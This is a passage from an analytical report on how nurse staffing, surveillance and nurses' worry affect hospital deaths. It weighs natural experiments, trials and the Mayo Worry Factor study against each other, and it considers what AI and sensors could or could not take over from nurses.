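The working-paper version, *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017), reports that the hospitals coped by postponing new technology that would have taken up staff time, moving less urgent patients to hospitals that had lost fewer nurses, and coordinating leave to avoid having too many nurses away at once. A ward that discovers at 7 p.m. that it is short of nurses can't do any of these things. The Danish measure may also have missed some harm, because it counted only deaths in hospital, and the rise in readmissions suggests that some patients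 went home in worse condition. The English estimate may also be too high.

Nursing homes had about 300 nurses for every doctor, compared with 3.3 in hospitals, so they had less backup when nurses left. Nurses also largely decided which residents needed to go to the hospital. In the working paper, fewer of the sickest residents went to the hospital after nurses left, and more residents died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated. Friedrich and Hackmann think the remaining nurses had too little time with each resident to judge who was in danger.

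Replacing nurses with AI is also a lasting change that a hospital can plan for, so in that respect the hospital resembles the Danish hospitals more than an English ward that is short-staffed for a day. But the Danish hospitals kept their doctors close by. At night, when one doctor covers several floors, an ordinary ward has less access to doctors than a hospital at noon but more than a nursing home.

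### Queensland: a law that added nurses

The Australian state of Queensland added nurses deliberately, unlike Denmark, which lost them by accident. From July 1, 2016, a law required 27 public hospitals to have an average of one nurse for every four patients on medical-surgical wards during the day and evening, and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the law didn't cover, using records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from 2018.

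The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%) in the hospitals covered by the law. They rose by 7% in the other hospitals, but that rise could be due to chance. Chance is not a good explanation for the difference between the two groups.

To link the improvement to nurse staffing, the team looked at how much staffing had changed at each hospital. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, with an interval of 1% to 14% that only just excludes no effect. At that rate, the hospitals would have had to cut each nurse's load by about two and a half patients to account for the whole gap between the groups. They probably cut it by much less, since 30 of the 36 hospitals with reliable staffing figures had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the law and 21 still did afterwards.

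So either the 7% understates how much nurses matter, or something else also improved in the hospitals under the law. The staffing figures came from surveys that only 32% of nurses answered before the law and 27% after it. Such rough measurements tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. But the government chose the 27 hospitals and may have given them attention that the others didn't get.

*RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a slide presentation of the results, estimates that the law prevented 145 deaths. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. Before the law, nearly one nurse in three said there were too few staff to detect early signs of deterioration. Where workloads fell by one patient per nurse, the odds that a nurse reported too little time to detect changes were 13% lower. The last two findings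 are based on nurses' opinions about their own work, but they concern monitoring and not just workload.

The evidence from Denmark and Queensland is stronger evidence of cause than studies in which nobody knows why staffing differed. In both places, patients did worse with fewer nurses or better with more. Nurse shortages probably cause some hospital deaths, but how many is much less certain.

### Assistants in place of nurses

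A hospital that can't find registered nurses (RNs) may hire more assistants. According to *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions*, a British RN needs a degree-level education and 2,300 hours of clinical placements, while an assistant can start with no formal training and takes a basic certificate on the job. Only registered staff give medicines and write care plans.

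Researchers call the RNs' share of all nursing hours the skill mix. *A quantitative systematic review of the association between nurse skill mix* (Twigg, Kutzer and colleagues, 2019) covered studies published between 2000 and 2018. Griffiths and colleagues cite it as evidence that studies usually find worse patient outcomes where the RNs' share is lower. Ball, Dall’Ora and colleagues reviewed the economic studies and concluded that replacing RNs with less trained staff is unlikely to be a cost-effective answer to a shortage.

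Yet in the large English ward study, the RNs' share of the staff made no difference. Two other explanations for this are more likely than that cheaper staff can replace RNs without making care worse.

One reason is that the RN share can rise while care gets worse. A ward with six RNs and four assistants has an RN share of 60%. If two assistants call in sick, the share rises to 75%, but the RNs now have to do the missing assistants' work too. Griffiths and colleagues interpret their result this way, as a sign that the whole team has to be large enough. The other reason is that their model already included days of low RN staffing and days of low assistant staffing. The RN share is calculated from the same hours, so it had little left to explain.

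In that model, a manager who swaps an RN for an assistant creates a day of low RN staffing, which carries a 7.9% higher hazard. Extra assistants don't seem to make up for missing RNs. The earlier English study linked both unusually low and unusually high assistant staffing with more deaths, and in the comparison of 138 hospital groups, those with more assistants per bed had higher death rates. Hospitals may well hire more assistants where patients are frail or confused and need someone beside them, so the assistants themselves probably aren't harming patients.

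The difference between RNs and assistants is clearer for some complications. Surgical patients who had low RN staffing on each of their first five days had a 59% higher risk of a blood clot in a deep vein, compared with a 33% higher risk for low assistant staffing.

The evidence on nurses' education is similar. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a Belgian study, found lower mortality where more nurses had a bachelor's degree, as Aiken's group had found across Europe in 2014. *The Association between the Mental Health Nurse-to-Registered Nurse Ratio and Patient Outcomes* reports that 15 of 20 such studies come from an overlapping group of researchers who used essentially the same method, so these findings are less independent than they look.

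### The temporary nurse

When assistants replace RNs, it is hard to know whether patients suffer because assistants have less training or for some other reason. Temporary RNs make a better test because they have the same license as the permanent nurses they replace, but may never have seen the ward or its patients before their shift.

Pappa, Giga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary Nurse Staffing in the Context of Nursing Shortages*, write that an experienced nurse in an unfamiliar hospital may not know how its computer system works, where the equipment is, how it handles medicines, whom to call when a patient gets worse, or how staff there actually reach each other. If such a nurse is caring for the man with the fast breathing rate, she can recognize the danger as well as anyone. But she didn't see him yesterday, and she may not know that the surgical doctor answers texts sooner than pages.

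In the English ward study, each 10-point increase in the share of RN hours that temporary nurses worked went with a 2.3% higher hazard of death. Griffiths and colleagues used this to estimate what happens when a hospital fills a gap with temporary RNs. The calculation goes roughly like this:

- Filling the gap with permanent RNs lowers the hazard by 7.7%, which multiplies it by 0.923.
- The gap is about 17% of RN hours, so filling it with temporary RNs raises their share by about 17 points and multiplies the hazard by about 1.04.
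- Together, 0.923 × 1.04 is about 0.96, a reduction of 4.1% when calculated without rounding.

Temporary RNs therefore gave a little over half the benefit of permanent ones. Agency assistants who filled in for missing assistants did worse, with a reduction of only 1.2%. This probably explains why agency staff prevent 62% fewer deaths in the cost estimates, which cover both RNs and assistants.

The 4.1% is a model's projection, not a reduction observed on wards. It is also imprecise, because the confidence interval for the effect of temporary nurses runs from about 1% to 4% per 10 points, and putting those ends into the calculation gives reductions of 6% and 1%.

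Hospitals usually book temporary nurses when permanent staff are off sick, a post has been empty for months, or unusually many patients are arriving. Patients may do worse on those days regardless of which nurses are working. The English model adjusts for low staffing and each patient's risk, which reduces this problem, but it can't adjust for disruption on the ward. Pappa and colleagues consider this a weakness of the whole field.

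The review by Pappa and colleagues includes several studies that found no harm from temporary nurses. Aiken's group found no link between agency nurses and either mortality or failure to rescue after allowing for staffing levels and working conditions. An English study linked temporary nurses to more deaths only where wards used a lot of them. Pappa and colleagues conclude that temporary nurses are not inherently unsafe, and that safety depends largely on how well they know the workplace.

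One comparison in the English data counts against that explanation. Some temporary nurses come from the hospital's own pool, called the bank, and others from outside agencies. Bank nurses should know the hospital better, so if familiarity were the reason, they should have done better than agency nurses, but the increase in hazard was 2.3% for both. Maybe knowing the hospital is not enough and a nurse has to know the ward or the patient. The question is still open, because *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022), a study of three hospitals, did find a difference between the two groups, according to Griffiths and colleagues. A study that counted how many shifts each temporary nurse had already worked on the ward would be a better test than either of these.

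### An AI that passes clinical exams

An AI that passes a nursing exam has shown some of the knowledge every temporary RN had to show to get a license. If patients still do worse with temporary nurses than with permanent ones, the exam leaves out something that keeps patients alive. A high score then doesn't show whether the AI can do what a permanent nurse does, because nobody has tested it for the missing part.

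In some ways the AI starts at a greater disadvantage than the temporary nurse. She is in the room with the patient, has spent thousands of hours with other patients, and took the exam only as the last step of her training.

In other ways an AI could do better than a temporary nurse, who gets a few minutes of handover before taking on five patients. Software can read every note in a patient's record before the shift begins, and a hospital can give it the phone list, the local rules for medicines and the name of tonight's surgeon. It can also be there every night, whereas a permanent nurse who returns after four days off may find five patients she has never met. If the problem is a lack of local knowledge, an AI might acquire much of that knowledge.

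How much an AI can learn about a patient depends on what people write down. A nurse who also worked the night before would know that a patient who usually jokes with the staff hasn't said a word since supper, but an AI can't learn that from a note that he "slept well".

Temporary staff also take up the time of permanent nurses, who have to show them around, answer their questions and check what they are unsure of. These interruptions may account for part of the higher hazard. An AI that sends nurses summaries to read and alerts to check could add to the hazard in the same way.

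The effect of an AI also depends on whether it fills an empty post or replaces a nurse. By the English estimates, a temporary RN is worse than a permanent one but better than an unfilled shift. Even a mediocre AI might therefore help on a ward that has failed for months to fill its night shift, as long as the hospital keeps trying to hire. If the hospital replaces a permanent nurse with the same AI, the AI has to match what that nurse did for patients, or a fully staffed ward could end up worse off than one with an agency nurse.

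## Surveillance: what nurses do between measurements

To find out whether patients on short-staffed wards die for lack of monitoring, researchers have had to measure nurses' surveillance itself.

Surveillance means that the nurse keeps looking, interpreting and deciding. The Nursing Interventions Classification, a standard catalog of nursing work, defines it as the "purposeful and ongoing acquisition, interpretation, and synthesis of patient data" (quoted in *Factors Affecting Nursing Surveillance Activity among Clinical Nurses*).

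An assistant who takes a patient's vital signs and moves on to the next bed has collected data but hasn't judged them. Kim and Cho (2023), in *Concept Analysis of Nursing Surveillance Using a Hybrid Model*, call this kind of data collection observation. They use "monitoring" for watching without evaluating or deciding, which fairly describes what a heart monitor does. Being in the room isn't enough either. A nurse watching the drip pump may not see that the patient has turned gray. A daughter who sits with him all night may see it without knowing what it means.

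### The cycle in one patient

Take the man who was breathing 26 times a minute at 2 a.m., two days after bowel surgery. His nurse might go through these steps:

1. Look. The RN goes to his room, feels his belly, checks the dressing and the urine bag, and asks how he is.
2. Compare with his usual state. At 10 p.m. he was breathing 16 times a minute and complaining about the food. Now he answers in single words.
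3. Interpret. Pain can speed up breathing, and so can an infection from a leaking bowel. A hard belly and very little urine point toward the leak.
4. Choose when to look again. The routine on this ward is every four hours, but the RN decides to be back in 15 minutes.
5. Act. The RN phones the doctor, or calls the rapid response team if he looks bad enough.

What a nurse finds on one round changes how they interpret the next. If a patient has had pain relief and is still breathing 26 times a minute, pain is less likely to be the cause.

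Kim and Cho interviewed ten experienced Korean nurses, one of whom described the second step. Her patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was usually 120 to 130 and had dropped to 100, while the heart rate had hardly changed. When she asked about dizziness, the patient reported feeling slightly dizzy and also sick, so the nurse suspected bleeding. A pressure of 100 isn't alarming on its own. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which English hospitals use, gives it two points whether the patient's usual pressure is 130 or 100.

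Nurses don't record much of this reasoning. *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities* searched Korean nurses' notes on gallbladder patients for signs of surveillance. Anticipating problems was the third most common activity, but in one example the nurse wrote about explaining a plan "based on identified needs", which doesn't show what problem the nurse was worried about.

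### Do missed checks explain the deaths?

Most research on this question has asked nurses what they left undone. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, a systematic review, found that almost all the studies linked low staffing to more missed care, but that every one relied on subjective measures. This is weak evidence, because a nurse may well remember more omissions after a bad shift than after a quiet one.

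*Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals* (Griffiths, Ball and colleagues, 2018) used computer records instead, covering 138,133 admissions to 32 wards of a hospital in Portsmouth, England, from 2012 to 2015. These are the same patients in whom each day of low RN staffing was associated with a 3% higher hazard of death. Staff entered vital signs into a system that recorded the time, and the patient's NEWS determined when the next set was due. The team counted a set as missed once it was overdue by more than two-thirds of the planned interval. A six-hourly check was therefore missed if it was more than four hours late, and an hourly check if it was more than 40 minutes late.

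By that definition, staff missed 16% of 2.9 million sets. They missed 9% in patients with low scores but 44% in the sickest, those with a score of six or more. Part of the gap comes from the schedule, because the sickest patients' sets are due more often, which leaves nurses less slack. But a delay is also most dangerous for these patients.

One more RN hour per patient per day was associated with only a small drop in missed checks on the sickest patients, from 44% to 43%. Extra assistants were associated with fewer missed checks overall, but not in the sickest patients.

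If missed checks explain why low staffing goes with more deaths, that link should shrink when the statistical model accounts for them. Griffiths and colleagues tested this with two measures of staffing and got opposite answers. When they counted days of below-average RN staffing, each day went with a 3% higher hazard of death. Accounting for missed checks reduced this to 1%, which could be chance, so missed checks seemed to explain the whole effect. When they used RN hours, each extra hour per patient went with a 3% lower hazard, whether or not the model included missed checks.

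A rough calculation suggests that missed checks explain almost none of the effect of RN staffing on deaths. Each day on which staff missed an above-average share of a very sick patient's checks was associated with a 34% higher hazard of death. If the missed checks caused all of that increase, an extra RN hour, which lowers the missed share by one percentage point, might spare about one very sick patient in a hundred such a day. That would lower the average hazard by about 0.3%, but the full effect of an RN hour was ten times as large. Griffiths and colleagues call the evidence ambiguous and think that more than one mechanism is involved.

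Vital signs are only part of the first step in the cycle, so the other steps may matter more. In the Portsmouth records, when a patient's score reached seven or more, a response followed within four hours in only half of the cases. A response meant a lower score, a move to intensive care or a decision to start end-of-life care. Some patients stay very ill despite good treatment, so not every case without a response is a failure. But somebody had taken the measurement in all of these cases, so a hospital that took every reading on time would still have this problem.

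### Asking nurses about surveillance directly

In *Effects of the nursing practice environment, nurse staffing, patient surveillance and escalation*, Al-ghraiybah, Lago and colleagues (2024) asked about surveillance as a whole instead of vital signs alone. They gave 304 nurses on 16 wards of a Sydney hospital a list of 13 activities and asked them to tick the ones they had had no time for on their last shift. Of these nurses, 19% ticked "adequate patient surveillance". The team compared the answers with records of 63,847 episodes of care, 1,617 of which ended in death in the hospital within 30 days.

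More patients died on wards where more nurses said they had missed surveillance. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses reporting this, the odds of death were 13% higher (95% confidence interval 3% to 23%), or 58% higher when the team left out two wards for older patients. Deaths also rose with the number of patients per nurse.

If the monitoring explanation is right, wards with fewer nurses should miss more surveillance. Al-ghraiybah and colleagues found no evidence of this (correlation 0.26). But with only 16 wards, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have overlooked a real link.

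The link with deaths is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Nurses described one shift in early 2021, and the team applied their answers to patients treated over three years. Patients who stayed on the same ward all received the same value, but the analysis didn't account for this grouping, and ignoring it usually makes the interval too narrow.

For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a ward's rapid response calls that escalated to resuscitation, patients had 18% lower odds of death. This is surprising because resuscitation is a last resort, so a high rate would not normally suggest good care. Al-ghraiybah and colleagues assume that frequent escalation shows nurses catching deterioration and following the policy, but they urge caution. Do-not-resuscitate orders could also explain the result, because a ward with many dying patients who had declined resuscitation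 would have many deaths and few resuscitations. The team had no data on these orders.

Connell, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Surveillance in the Association Between the Nurse Work Environment*, used a 2018 survey of 1,597 nurses in Queensland to study why nurses with better working conditions also rate their hospital's safety culture more highly. Surveillance, measured by how often nurses said they examined their patients, accounted for only about 2% of the link. The safety culture ratings are the nurses' own opinions, so the study provides little evidence about harm to patients.

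### ENCORE: a trial of hands-on assessment

Better evidence comes from a trial that changed surveillance but not staffing. *Transforming nursing assessment in acute hospitals* (Douglas, Alexeev and colleagues, 2024) reports ENCORE (evidence-based nursing core assessment), the first large trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 34 general wards in Australia to a new way of assessing patients or to usual care. Two private hospitals withdrew because of ward closures and mergers, leaving 10 intervention and 19 control wards in five hospitals, with 29,385 admissions.

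On the intervention wards, nurses were to examine every patient at the start of every shift by looking, feeling and listening, rather than relying on electronic readings. Each RN received a stethoscope. The RN responsible for a patient also joined the doctors' round. Each ward worked out how to fit this in, with help from outside facilitators and a nurse the trial paid for two days a week. After six months of preparation, the team measured patient outcomes over the next six months.

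The researchers expected fewer calls to the medical emergency team, the Australian name for a rapid response team, and designed the trial to detect a fall of 25%. These are the results, with rates per 1,000 admissions:

| Outcome | Intervention wards | Control wards | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team calls | 86.8 | 90.4 | 1.31 (0.98 to 1.77) |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 8.6 | 9.9 | 1.37 (0.73 to 2.55) |
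| Resuscitations on the ward | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.65 (0.36 to 1.16) |
| Unexpected deaths | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.94 (0.60 to 1.46) |

A ratio above 1 means more events on the intervention wards after adjustment for differences between patients. The best estimate for calls is a 31% rise, but the results are compatible with anything from a 2.5% fall to a 77% rise. The other three intervals also include both benefit and harm, and Douglas and colleagues call the overall result inconclusive.

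The unadjusted rates look better for the intervention wards, probably because their patients were about four years younger, had fewer other illnesses and left sooner. A patient who leaves sooner has less time to need an emergency call, and the adjusted figure for calls accounts for length of stay.

The average may combine two opposite effects. Among patients with no other illnesses, the rate of emergency calls was 40% lower on the intervention wards (ratio 0.60, interval 0.42 to 0.86), but among patients with three or more other illnesses, it was higher. For the rarer outcomes, the team split patients into those with at most one other illness and those with two or more. On the intervention wards, the odds of unexpected death were 40% lower in the healthier group (0.60, interval 0.36 to 0.99), while the odds of an unplanned intensive care admission were nearly three times as high in the sicker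 group (2.79, interval 1.42 to 5.47).

The researchers planned in advance to compare patients by their other illnesses, which makes the pattern more credible than one found by searching through the data. However, they chose the dividing line for the rarer outcomes after seeing how few events there were, and 29 wards is a small number. Douglas and colleagues advise drawing only tentative conclusions.

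Nurses on the control wards also watched their patients, so ENCORE tested whether more thorough assessment helps. It can't show what would happen if a hospital stopped surveillance.

### How the result became a success story

The Queensland University of Technology (QUT), which led the trial, said in a press release that the study showed how nursing assessment "can enhance hospital safety". The release reported the 40% lower rate of emergency calls in patients with no other illnesses and the higher rate in sicker patients, and it ended with Douglas saying that the trial demonstrates "that nurses save lives". It left out the overall result, including that the trial had missed its main goal.

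The trade magazine OR Manager went further, presenting the hoped-for benefit as fact in its headline, *Engaging ward nurses in optimized assessments improves hospital safety* (2024). Two years later, Connell and colleagues, who include Douglas, cited ENCORE as showing that hands-on assessment can prevent emergency calls and deaths. That is true, at most, of the healthier patients. If someone uses this trial to defend nurses' jobs, the hospital's lawyers will probably check the claim against the results table.

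### When more emergency calls are good news

After seeing the results, Douglas and colleagues proposed that nurses can deal with early trouble themselves when a patient is otherwise healthy, but that calling the team at once may be safest for a patient who also has heart failure and kidney disease. If so, the extra calls were good care, and the team's attention shifted during the trial to the patients who needed it most.

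That explanation is plausible, but others fit too. A nurse who listens to the chest of a man with chronic lung disease every shift will hear wheezing every shift, and may call the team about something that is normal for him. Or the new routine may have taken time from other care, so that the most complicated patients got sicker before anyone called.

The rise in intensive care admissions suggests that the calls weren't false alarms, because intensive care units don't usually admit patients who could stay on the ward. The rise doesn't show whether the calls came earlier or later than they would have otherwise. To find that out, researchers would need to know how long each patient had shown warning signs before the call, and how ill the patient was by then.

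Deaths would be the most important evidence. The odds ratio for unexpected death was 0.94 across all patients, so if it was 0.60 in the healthier group, it was probably above 1 in the sicker one. With only 222 unexpected deaths in the whole trial, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the extra calls saved lives.

A trial can avoid some of this confusion by counting only the calls that better nursing could have prevented. *Implementation evaluation of an evidence-informed hospital inpatient nursing framework (HIRAID® Inpatient)* is a protocol for a trial in which reviewers will read the records and pick out those calls. *The ACCELERATE Plus (assessment and communication excellence for safe patient outcomes) Trial* will test a 16-part physical assessment at the start of each shift, together with bedside handovers and better communication with doctors. If the combination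 works, it will be hard to tell which of the three helped.

### What a sensor does better

The Portsmouth figures are a good argument for sensors. Nurses get called away to other rooms, and they have a reason not to wake a sleeping patient for a blood pressure reading. A chest patch stays on the patient and can count breaths overnight without waking anyone.

Nurses are sometimes right to skip a check. Griffiths and colleagues cite Danish research in which checking low-risk patients every 8 hours was no better than every 12, and they note that nurses have to choose between a scheduled measurement and other patients' needs. But they conclude that nurses don't always choose correctly, and a 44% miss rate in the sickest patients is hard to explain as good judgment.

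Even when every check is done on time, the gaps between checks are long. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, the protocol for a trial of wearable sensors, puts the usual interval on a general ward at 4 to 8 hours. It cites a finding that, among patients whose heart or breathing stopped, 59% had at least one abnormal vital sign in the 4 hours before, so the whole warning period can fall between two routine checks. The protocol also notes that staff often measure breathing rates inaccurately.

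*Performance of Continuous Digital Monitoring of Vital Signs with a Wearable Sensor* (Joshi, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) compared a sensor with nurses' measurements in 500 acutely ill patients and found good agreement for heart rate. Such comparisons are harder to interpret for breathing, because when the sensor and the nurse disagree, the nurse may be wrong.

For the man with the fast breathing, a sensor would cover these parts of the cycle:

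| Step | What the sensor and its software can do | What still needs someone at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Record heart rate, breathing rate and, on some devices, temperature or oxygen all night | See his color, feel his belly, check the wound, ask how he feels |
| Compare | Set the readings against his own earlier ones | Notice that he has stopped joking |
| Interpret | Flag a reading or trend as abnormal | Examine him to tell pain from a leaking bowel |
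| Choose when to look again | Keep measuring, so that nobody has to choose for these readings | Decide how soon to go back and examine him |
| Act | Send an alarm | Treat him, and make sure a doctor comes |

The sensor is most useful at the first step, for the few signs it measures, and it can help with the second. It would probably have detected his rising breathing rate well before the assistant came round at 2 a.m. It is less useful for the steps further down the table, although a doctor or an AI reading the data remotely could do some of the interpreting.

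Earlier detection doesn't guarantee that more patients survive. Griffiths and colleagues cite a review in which continuous monitoring detected deterioration sooner than usual care, but there wasn't enough evidence that patients did better. Researchers were still setting up trials to settle this when the WARD-AMS protocol came out in December 2025. One possible reason for doubt is that half of the very high scores in the Portsmouth data led to no visible response within four hours.

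*Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a review of nine studies, reports that nurses felt more secure because the monitors caught deterioration earlier. They also described too much data, stress from constantly changing readings, and less contact with patients.

The loss of contact matters most if a hospital uses the sensors to cancel its rounds. Staff then lose a chance to see the patient, as they do when voice agents take over teaching. A chest patch sends a man's breathing rate to a screen without anyone entering his room. If he is bleeding but his breathing rate stays normal, staff may not see him until someone brings breakfast.

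## Worry: recognizing a sick patient before the numbers change

A nurse who checks on that bleeding man may feel uneasy even though his breathing, pulse and blood pressure are normal. Researchers use the word "worry" for a nurse's judgment that a patient is getting worse, whether or not the measurements show it. Many hospitals accept worry as a reason to call the rapid response team. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites one hospital where it prompted nearly a quarter of the team's calls. Other hospitals accept worry only if the vital signs are also abnormal, or don't accept it at all.

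Nurses often have trouble explaining why they are worried. The nursing researcher Patricia Benner and her colleagues defined intuition as "a judgment without a rationale". A broader term is tacit knowledge, which means knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words. It is tempting to conclude that no machine could take over this part of nursing, but that argument combines three claims:

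- Nurses notice deterioration early, before the vital signs reach an alarm threshold.
- Nurses notice things that are not in the record.
- Nurses can't say what they noticed.

Any of these can be true without the others. A nurse who spots a slow rise in a patient's breathing rate has noticed it early, but the numbers are in the record and software could spot the same trend. A nurse who sees that a man has turned gray can describe the change but may not write it down. Software then lacks the information, though a camera might supply it. The knowledge is tacit only when the nurse can't describe the sign at all.

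### What makes nurses worry

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) collected 170 descriptions of worry from 18 studies of general wards, merged them into 37 signs, and grouped the signs under ten indicators. The table sorts the indicators by how a nurse would notice them.

| Main channel | Indicator, with examples | What a device or the record could supply |
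|---|---|---|
| Sight | Agitation: restless, pulling at tubes | Camera: the movement |
| Sight | Nurse's own observation: looks ill, a fixed gaze, not his normal face | Camera: the face, and earlier footage to compare it with |
| Sound and sight | Breathing: wheezing, gasping, no full sentences | Microphone: the sounds. Record: breathing rate and oxygen |
| Touch and sight | Circulation: pale or gray, clammy, cold feet | Camera: color, in good light. Record: pulse and blood pressure. Clammy skin needs a hand or a special sensor |
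| Touch and sight | Temperature: fever, shivering | Record: temperature. Camera: shivering |
| Talk | Mental state: drowsy, vague, confused | Microphone: muddled answers, if someone asks questions |
| Talk | Pain: new or getting worse | Microphone: complaints. Record: a pain score, if someone asked |
| Talk | Patient feels unwell: a sense of doom, "not right" | Microphone: what the patient tells someone |
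| Knowledge of the patient | No progress: not eating, not recovering as expected | Record: the operation, the treatment, and meals if staff noted them |
| Unknown | Knowing without a rationale: gut feeling | Record: only the worry itself, if the nurse enters it |

Knowledge of the patient matters for most of the other rows too. A pale face is more alarming if it was pink yesterday.

Some of the signs that worry nurses are vital signs, but most of the studies that mentioned these described nurses reacting to minor changes, such as a breathing rate slightly higher than the previous day's.

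Gut feeling appears in 11 of the 13 studies that used interviews and similar methods, but in none of the five that analyzed calls to rapid response teams. The hospitals' forms may have had no box for it, or nurses may usually find a reason when they have to give one to call for help. If they do, they can put more of their worry into words than the interviews suggest.

### The Mayo Clinic study

To find out whether worried nurses are right, researchers have to record the worry before anyone knows the patient's outcome. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues did this in *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The nurses gave every patient a Worry Factor from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and updated it if they changed their minds. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the patient wasn't deteriorating, and scores of 2 to 4 meant increasing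 worry. The nurses recorded the scores on forms kept out of the medical record.

The team collected forms on 3,185 patients, covering 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift, usually eight hours), or 93% of the expected number. Serious worry was rare, with about 98% of the scores at the start of a shift being 0 or 1. The 169 outcome events were 86 rapid response calls, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 resuscitation calls.

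Three reviewers then examined 492 possible deteriorations, in which the nurse had given a 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked a doctor or other provider to come. The reviewers had no contact with the patients and didn't know the scores. A case counted as confirmed if at least two of them thought the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. They confirmed 380 cases, or 77%. Nurses in their first year were right less often than the others (68% against 79%, P=0.04).

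The team also used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the score predicted a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was transferred had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who wasn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

The Worry Factor reached 0.96 with all five levels, and 0.92 when the team merged them into three (0 or 1, 2, and 3 or 4). Scores of 3 and 4 were so rare that most of this difference must come from separating 0 from 1. Even slight unease about a patient who didn't seem to be deteriorating was apparently informative.

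### How much a worried nurse raises the risk

An AUROC doesn't give the danger to a particular patient. For that we need a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a score is in two groups:

Likelihood ratio = share of transferred patients who had the score ÷ share of other patients who had the score

The ratio for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 20.9) and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone (27.1 to 60.1). The paper's results section shows that the 40.4 applies only to a score of 4, but its discussion section mistakenly reports it for scores of 3 and above.

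The ratio multiplies the odds, not the risk. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the ordinary risk of a transfer at 0.15% a day, so the calculation goes like this:

1. Of 10,000 patients, 15 go to intensive care that day and 9,985 don't. The odds are 15 to 9,985.
2. A score of 3 or 4 multiplies the odds by 17.8, which makes them 267 to 9,985. The risk is 267 ÷ (267 + 9,985), or 2.6%.
3. A score of 4 multiplies the original odds by 40.4, which makes them 606 to 9,985. The risk is 606 ÷ (606 + 9,985), or 5.7%.

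So about 94 of every 100 patients with the highest score would not go to intensive care within a day. Those 94 aren't necessarily false alarms, because a ward can treat many deteriorating patients itself.

The ordinary risk of 0.15% may be too low. At three shifts a day, 76 transfers in 31,159 patient-shifts is a risk of about 0.7% a day. With that starting risk, the same likelihood ratios give risks of about 12% and 23%. The likelihood ratio measures how informative the worry is, but the final risk also depends on how sick the ward's patients are to begin with.

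### Reasons to doubt the Mayo figures

A worried nurse can cause the event that the worry is supposed to predict. After raising a score, the nurses called a provider in 93% to 98% of cases. A score of 4 was followed by a rapid response call within 24 hours in 63% of cases, and nurses make many of those calls. Transfers to intensive care are a better test, because a doctor has to agree to them. But an equally sick patient whose nurse didn't call might have stayed on the ward and been counted as healthy.

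This problem can also make nurses look worse. If a nurse calls early and the doctor's treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care, the worry counts as a false alarm in the AUROC. The reviewers' check helps because it doesn't depend on a transfer to intensive care. But the reviewers could read the medical record, and a note about the nurse's call may have influenced them.

The nurses also knew the patients' vital signs. A nurse who has just measured a very low blood pressure will give the patient a high score, but any early warning score would be high too. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that the nurses' scores had a higher AUROC than most published warning scores, but they didn't calculate a warning score for the same patients. Their study therefore shows that nurses can recognize sick patients up to a day before a transfer, but not that they do so before vital signs change.

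Missed cases are the hardest to count. Of the patients nurses flagged, 77% were deteriorating, but that figure doesn't measure how many deteriorating patients they missed. A patient who got worse unnoticed and recovered without a call doesn't appear anywhere in the results.

Researchers can count misses in a simulation because they know what is wrong with the patient. *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?* (Massey, Chaboyer and Anderson, 2016) describes a study that filmed 44 Australian nurses in eight-minute scenarios. The median score for situational awareness, or keeping track of what is happening, was 50%. Younger nurses did better, which doesn't fit well with the idea that nurses' worry becomes more accurate over the years, though a simulation with an actor or a mannequin may lack the cues that experienced nurses rely on.

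The study also took place at a single hospital, where the team says nurses are carefully selected and highly trained. On 611 patient-shifts, a charge nurse separately scored the same patient, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But when very few patients are deteriorating, two nurses can agree that often by nearly always saying no.

### Worry when the vital signs are normal

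*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) comes closer to testing whether nurses notice trouble before the vital signs change. Nurses on three surgical wards recorded their worry alongside the vital signs for a year. The vital signs were normal in 18,727 of 46,571 measurements, and the nurses were worried in 605 of those cases (3%). They called a doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to necessary treatment.

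On at least 32 occasions, a nurse got a patient needed treatment while the patient's vital signs looked normal, which is good evidence that nurses can notice illness early. Those cases make up only about one in 20 of the times a nurse was worried, but nobody knows how many of the other worried nurses were right, because most of them didn't call for help. The study also doesn't show how many patients with normal vital signs and an unworried nurse got worse later.

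These nurses used the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS), a checklist of Douw's ten indicators except gut feeling. Nurses rate their worry separately. Its developers tested DENWIS on 3,522 surgical patients, 102 of whom died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care.

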